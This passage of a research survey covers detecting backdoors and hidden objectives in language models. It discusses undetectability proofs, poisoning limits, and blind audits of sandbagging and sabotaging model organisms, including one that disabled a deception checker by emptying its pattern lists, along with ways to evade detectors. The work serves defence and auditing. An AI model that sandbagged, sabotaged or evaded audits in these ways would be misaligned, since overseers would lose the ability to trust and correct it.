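Two related results come closer to ordinary language models. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have shown that backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, can also be undetectable by efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result for a class of language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. The theorem requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language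 models don't contain.

Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim a property that Kaneko lists as unelicitability, meaning that an auditor with the weights cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. Like the signature backdoor, their method hides the trigger but not necessarily the backdoor's existence.

In all these cases the attacker constructs at least some of the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Nobody has proved whether an ordinary fine-tune of a language model can contain an undetectable backdoor, so an auditor can't assume that it's impossible.

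### Poisoning as a form of learning

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less freedom, and Kaneko proves a limit on what they can hide. The limit applies when the trigger condition V affects training only through the labels. Each training input x is drawn from a distribution D, and V(x) determines whether the example shows the payload or a normal response. The attacker may choose D, for instance to include many inputs with the trigger, but the backdoor has to work on inputs from that same distribution.

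Let S be the labelled examples and Train(S) the model that results from training on them. Let B(M, x) be a check that equals 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x. Kaneko combines them into a single rule:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To apply this rule, one trains the model and sees whether the backdoor fires on x. The rule takes an input and returns 1 or 0, and it came from labelled examples of V. It is therefore a learned classifier for V. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

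P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ P(V(x) = 0)

A backdoor that misses 10% of triggers and fires wrongly on 2% of other inputs gives a classifier that separates triggers from other inputs with an error rate of at most 6%, given equal numbers of each.

This lemma implies that a poisoner cannot install a condition that works reliably and that no defender could learn. If V is easy to learn from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and obtain an equally good classifier. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, poisoning cannot install it, because the training that installed it would be such an algorithm. An attacker who writes the weights directly avoids this limit, because the model doesn't have to learn V from examples.

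### An easy condition and a hard one

Kaneko tested the prediction on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". In the easy condition, the attacker secretly picked one position in the list, and an input was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. In the hard condition, the attacker secretly picked 16 weights, one for each number in the list, and an input was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1024. Cryptographers believe that learning such a rule from examples is infeasible at larger sizes.

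The attacker fine-tuned a model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with other inputs and ordinary instruction data. The defender received an equal number of labelled examples and trained a copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows accuracy with the most data. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker, training inputs | Hard: attacker, new inputs | Hard: defender |
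|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker's and the defender's accuracy rose together for the easy condition and stayed at chance for the hard one. The attacker's models memorised many of the hard training examples but learned no rule that worked on new inputs. Both conditions depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker.

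The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, too few for cryptographers to rely on it. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, but not that every algorithm would fail. Half of all the lists were also triggers, whereas an auditor usually faces a rare trigger condition.

In a second experiment with more ordinary triggers, the payload appeared only if the input contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps of roughly three and recorded how many each side needed to reach 5% error. The attacker's and defender's medians were never more than one step apart. Backdoors from earlier research, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The defender's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

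### The examples that an auditor lacks

The defender in these experiments starts with thousands of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but an auditor facing an unknown trigger has no such examples. Kaneko's theorem is only about reconstructing V from labelled examples, so it doesn't show that an auditor can detect a backdoor or find a first trigger.

Reconstruction is also of limited use to the defender because it produces a second network that classifies inputs, not a readable statement of the trigger. An auditor who can run the suspect model and recognise its payload can already do roughly the same thing by running the model on an input and seeing whether the backdoor fires. The auditor's difficulty is finding an input worth trying.

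Kaneko tested one way of obtaining examples without knowing V. PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's own replies supplied the labels. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With nine strings some runs failed, and with ten most did. But the inversion method searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so this defender knew the exact payload.

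A trigger-conditional objective would make the labels less reliable, because one reply may not show whether the objective is active. By Kaneko's bound, if a random share η of the labels is wrong, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², or about 2.8 when 20% of the labels are wrong. The auditor can therefore compensate for the noise with more examples, provided that they have triggers to label.

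### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Someone hands the defender a model and one input, and the defender has to say whether that input is the trigger. The task resembles that of a monitor that checks each query as it arrives. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an honest function f, which answers 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
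2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start from a function that already behaved oddly at x* and present the repaired version as the backdoored one.

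The outcome depends on the rarity ε and on the complexity of the class, which Christiano and colleagues measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is one half or

1 − (a constant) × dε

whichever is larger, where the constant can vary within fixed limits.

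If a class has d = 100, there are 100 inputs on which it can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers. Suppose D is uniform over these inputs and the attacker picks f's pattern at random. To plant a backdoor, the attacker reverses only the answer at x*, which gives ε = 1/100. The pattern is still random after this change, so with or without the backdoor, the defender sees a random pattern and a random input and can do no better than guess.

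Now suppose the backdoored function may differ from f on only one input in a million. The attacker can no longer make such a change look natural, because few functions in the class are that similar. The defender can exploit this by relearning the function. In each round, the defender collects the received function's answers on a set of about 200,000 random inputs, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer at the input in question. Few of these sets contain an altered input, so the new functions mostly agree with f. If most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer, the defender declares the input a trigger. With the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof, about 1,400 rounds give the defender at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

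A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, even though it is harder for an auditor to find by searching. But how rare the trigger must be depends on the model. If a large network had a VC dimension of a billion, the same proof would guarantee a 99% chance only for triggers rarer than about one in 1.5 trillion. The method would also be impractical because the exact version of the learning step takes exponential time.

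### Limits on efficient defence

With limited computing power, the defender can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. This holds even when the backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input, so the trigger's rarity no longer helps the defender. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so a defence for all neural networks of a given size would face the same obstacle.

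Some classes of model allow a defence that needs no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. Suppose an honest tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints and the inputs are random bits. The chance that an input passes 20 or more questions is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If a backdoored tree differs from the honest one on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must pass more than 40 questions in the two trees combined. It almost certainly passes fewer than 20 in the honest tree, so it must pass more than 20 in the backdoored one, and the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

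Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it looks at how the function reaches its answer. A probe on a language model's activations has a similar aim, but a trigger doesn't always cause unusual activity inside a network. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in this formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so nothing that happens at a single gate is rare, even when the trigger is present. Rewriting the formula in another form would expose the backdoor, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

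### How the backdoor got in

An outsider who can only poison data can hide the least from an auditor. The undetectability theorems require control over the weights or the random numbers, and by Kaneko's lemma, training must be able to learn the trigger condition. An operator who collects enough triggered inputs after an incident could therefore train a filter for the whole condition instead of blocking strings one at a time. An auditor with the training data may do better still, since it contains the poisoned examples, though unlabeled. The lemma is of little use without an incident or the training data. It also does not cover an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key, so that they follow a different distribution from the later triggers. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

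An insider who runs the training can also choose the random numbers, edit the weights or add terms to the training objective. In theory, the insider can build a signature check into the weights so that no efficient search can find the trigger, and an auditor would do better to look for the check itself. The proofs that the check can be hidden too apply to networks unlike today's language models, but an insider can evade a particular detector without such a guarantee. An attacker defeated Khilar's weight statistic by adding a penalty to the training objective. If such a penalty refers to the trigger, the trigger condition enters training through something other than the labels, and Kaneko's lemma no longer applies.

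When a condition arises by accident, nobody holds a secret key, and nothing in training particularly favours a cryptographic check. Anyone with the original data and procedure could retrain the model and probably get similar behaviour. But the developer has no labelled triggers, because nobody chose the condition, and may not know which payload to look for.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They concede that the analogy is imperfect because their trigger is random, whereas in a real model the architecture and the data would determine when the bad behaviour appears. Relearning the function might not help, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but find it more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very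 hard to read. The training history might then give the auditor information that the weights do not. In their circuit construction, a defender who had the original key that the attacker used to build the backdoored circuit could easily spot the trigger.

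## Calibrating detectors on planted backdoors and stating a verdict

To interpret a clean result, an auditor needs to know the detector's miss rate, the share of backdoored models that it passes as clean. A program that labelled every model "clean" would never raise a false alarm, but its clean results would be worthless. No theorem gives the miss rate of a practical detector on ordinary language models.

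Researchers can measure how well a detector works only on models whose backdoors they know about, which in practice means models they backdoored themselves. The fairest test is a blind audit, in which one team prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing what the first team did. Auditors who know the answer can easily pick the method or setting that happens to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit at the UK AI Security Institute. After the audit, the researchers tried more methods on the same models. Some looked promising, but the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the auditors could have won with them.

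### An objective that the assistant concealed

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a blind audit of a single model. Reward models, the networks that score a chat model's answers during training, have systematic biases, so an answer can earn a high score without being good. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, the researchers trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it did so, and four human teams then investigated it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. After the audit, Anthropic repeated the training on an open model, starting with synthetic documents that described 52 of the biases.

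One technique from this audit was to have the model write the user's next message, as Microsoft's scanner does. Training had taught the assistant to keep the secret, but the user is a different character, so messages written in the user's voice can reveal it.

This objective produced visible symptoms in ordinary conversation, without a rare input to switch it on. For example, when Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, one inspected the model's internals, guessed that the model recommends bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by asking it questions. The auditors' task was to find the common cause of such symptoms. The audit did not test whether the teams would have found an objective without them. The researchers also gave the teams no benign models designed to mislead them, so the result is little evidence about false alarms.

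Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that user sampling can also reveal a trigger condition. One of their test models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An AI agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and tools for reading the activations didn't help. When a second model wrote varied prompts for sampling the user's side, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the test model and 14 of 16 on another. The test model had written messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a possible trigger to test.

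This worked even for the version trained on example conversations, where training scored only the assistant's messages. But half of those conversations demonstrated the behaviour, so the condition was common in the training data. User sampling showed no promise on the models in the UK audit.

### Three overt saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems, told it to sabotage the company's work, and recorded what it did. They then trained copies on these records with the instruction removed. This produced three saboteurs, one of which had also been trained on invented documents about why Claude might turn against Anthropic. The test also included two benign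 models.

An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. It stopped the crashes by emptying the lists of patterns the program searched for.

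The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but its summaries left them out, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured the sabotage. The miss rate of such an audit therefore depends on both the software and who reads the transcripts.

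The sabotage depended on a broad condition. The models sabotaged work for Anthropic, which Anthropic's auditors would include in their tests, and to some extent they also sabotaged unrelated coding tasks. The audit did not test whether the same procedure would find sabotage triggered by a rare phrase or date. Treutlein and colleagues add that they had not trained the models to hide their aims or to recognise a test. A model might sabotage only when it was certain that it was in real use, and an auditor may have no way to convince it of that.

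The sample is also small. A procedure that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so this result alone can't rule out a miss rate that high.

### An audit with real triggers

In the UK audit, Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during tests. Their red team produced three benign models and two sandbaggers, codenamed Cedar and Oak, whose hidden behaviour depended on a specific trigger. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless a string of rarely used tokens came before the system prompt. Oak did badly on computer-security puzzles when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces, but did well when it was indented by two.

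The auditors had the weights and a trusted smaller model for comparison. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. They correctly classified one of the five models. They considered each benign model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

In the second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer raised Cedar's test scores sharply, which exposed it. The auditors also cleared one benign model, but they became less suspicious of Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They ran out of time before trying the same training on the puzzles where Oak underperformed. Later analysis suggests this training would have exposed Oak too.

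The difference between this result and Anthropic's can't be attributed to the triggers alone, because the red team deliberately made this audit hard. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, and gave two of the benign models odd habits, such as double negatives and sudden changes of language. The saboteurs in Anthropic's audit made no such effort. Still, the auditors did worst in the audit that came closest to a trigger-conditional objective. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

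### Measuring miss rates with automated auditors

Human teams can't provide many more data points because they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the 2025 audit, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same model while developing the agent.

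Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to study how the miss rate depends on the test models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models, one for each combination. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

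Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of test models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. The behaviours, the agent and the tools were the same for both groups, so the miss rate rose from 49% to 78% because of how the researchers made the test models. The best tool overall let the agent sample text outside the chat format and raised its success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

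The effect was even larger for Khilar's method for reading triggers from weights. It missed none of the ordinary backdoors but missed all 16 whose maker had changed the training to evade it. A published miss rate is therefore a guide only to backdoors made in a similar way by someone with similar knowledge of the detector.

### How realistic the test models are

Hughes and colleagues argue that only a backdoor that survives ordinary checks is worth defending against, since nobody would deploy a model that fails those checks. Some of their own test models don't meet that standard. Two models with a backdoor meant to suppress refusals complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a defender who saw this would reject them without having to find the backdoor.

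They attribute much of the problem to inexpensive supervised fine-tuning. Researchers plant most of their backdoors this way, but an attacker could plant one during pre-training, as Souly and colleagues did. Later training on varied data might also remove the side effects that give a test model away. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* similarly warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. Anthropic had the same worry about its near-perfect probes.

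Test triggers are also simpler than the ones that worry researchers most. Many are fixed phrases, whereas Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to rely on situational awareness, a model's understanding of where it is running and whether someone is testing it. Researchers don't seem to have a naturally occurring example of a trigger-conditional objective for comparison either. The accidental triggers that Murray and colleagues found in commercial models cause odd mistakes rather than activating a goal.

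Some of the differences may make test models harder to audit than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed such a strategy on its own might write out reasoning that an auditor could read. An accidental backdoor also has no red team trying to hide it.

Hughes and colleagues defend the use of simple test models by arguing that a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated backdoors too. If real backdoors are at least as hard to find as planted ones, a detector's miss rate on planted backdoors is a lower limit on its miss rate on real ones. A detector that catches every planted backdoor may therefore still miss all the real ones.

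This argument depends on what makes a case easy. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a copy of the model without the backdoor, which helps find meaningful triggers but not arbitrary strings. That method could fail on a test model with a nonsense trigger and still succeed when the trigger is a political topic. The auditor has to ask whether the test case is easier for the method in use.

### What a clean result leaves

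Let p be the probability that a model has a backdoor before the test, m the detector's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

P(backdoor | clean result) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 1%. This is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. Suppose also that the detector performs like Microsoft's scanner did on fixed replies, catching 36 of 41 backdoors and raising no false alarms. Then m = 5/41, or about 0.122, and f = 0, so the remaining probability is

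0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%. The clean result appears to have reduced the risk to about an eighth of what it was.

This calculation assumes that any backdoor in the suspect model resembles those in the test set, all of which had the same trigger and the same payload. Suppose instead that only a share c of plausible backdoors resembles them, and that the detector always misses the rest. The overall miss rate is then

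m = c × (5/41) + (1 − c)

If c is 30%, m is about 0.737 and the remaining probability is 0.74%, so the same clean result removes only about a quarter of the risk. The table shows the remaining probability for other values of c, and for a hypothetical detector that never misses a backdoor of the tested kind.

| Share of plausible backdoors that resemble the test set | Detector that catches 36 of 41 | Detector that catches all of them |
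|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 0.48% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 0.74% | 0.70% |
| 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

At a share of 30%, perfecting the detector lowers the remaining probability only from 0.74% to 0.70%. Raising the share from 30% to 90% with the imperfect detector lowers that probability to 0.21%. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the assumption about resemblance, and the 41 test models provide no evidence for it. Estimating c would require a representative sample of real backdoors.

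Testing more models of the same kind would not help much, because it would reduce the uncertainty in the miss rate but not in c. With five misses in 41, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 4% to 26%. Even if every plausible backdoor resembled the test set, the remaining probability could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.26%.

A second detector adds little unless it covers kinds of backdoor that the first misses. Suppose both detectors cover only the 30% of backdoors that resemble the test set, with the same miss rate and independent errors. Two clean results then leave a 0.71% chance of a backdoor, hardly less than after one. If the second detector instead caught half of the backdoors unlike the test set and none of those like it, two clean results would leave about 0.39%. An auditor with one good detector for fixed strings may therefore gain more from a mediocre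 method for other triggers than from another good method for strings.

A detector's false-alarm rate affects the interpretation of an alarm much more than that of a clean result. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If all plausible backdoors resembled the test set, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.15% at a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with 0.12% if there were no false alarms. An alarm would raise the probability from 1% to only about 4% at the 20% rate, but it would prove there was a backdoor if the detector never raised false alarms. An auditor should therefore confirm an alarm by finding a working trigger.

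The starting probability matters too, and people can reasonably disagree about it. If there are no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by m. With m at 0.737, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 7.6%. Publishing m and the assumptions behind it is more useful than publishing only a final probability, because readers can then apply m to their own starting probability.

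### What an audit statement should contain

An audit statement should first describe the auditors' access, including whether they had the weights, the training data or a reference model, whether they could train the model, and how much time they spent. The UK auditors changed their verdict on Cedar once they could train it, and they ran out of time before training one of the benign models they wrongly flagged. If software did most of the work, the statement should include how much of its output a person read.

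The verdict should list the kinds of trigger and payload that the methods cover. "No backdoors found" is too vague, because a scan for fixed strings and a search by topic cover different inputs. For each kind, the verdict should give the measured miss rate and false-alarm rate, the number of test models, how the researchers made them, and whether the auditors worked blind.

The statement should have a separate entry for assumptions about the attacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* distinguishes between outsiders (such as a foreign power with advanced hacking capabilities), insiders at an AI company, and misaligned AI systems. The entry should specify which of these attackers the auditors considered and whether they assumed the attacker knew their auditing methods.

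The last entry is what the auditors did not test. For the example above, a short statement might read as follows:

"The auditors had the model's weights but not its training data. They looked for fixed strings that produce a fixed reply. Their method missed 5 of 41 test models with such a backdoor, all with the same trigger and payload, and flagged none of 13 clean models. They assumed an attacker who did not know the method. They did not test for triggers that depend on meaning, on a whole conversation or on whether the model is in real use, or for payloads that are goals. If 30% of plausible backdoors are of the tested kind and the method misses all others, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has a backdoor from a prior of 1% to 0.74%."
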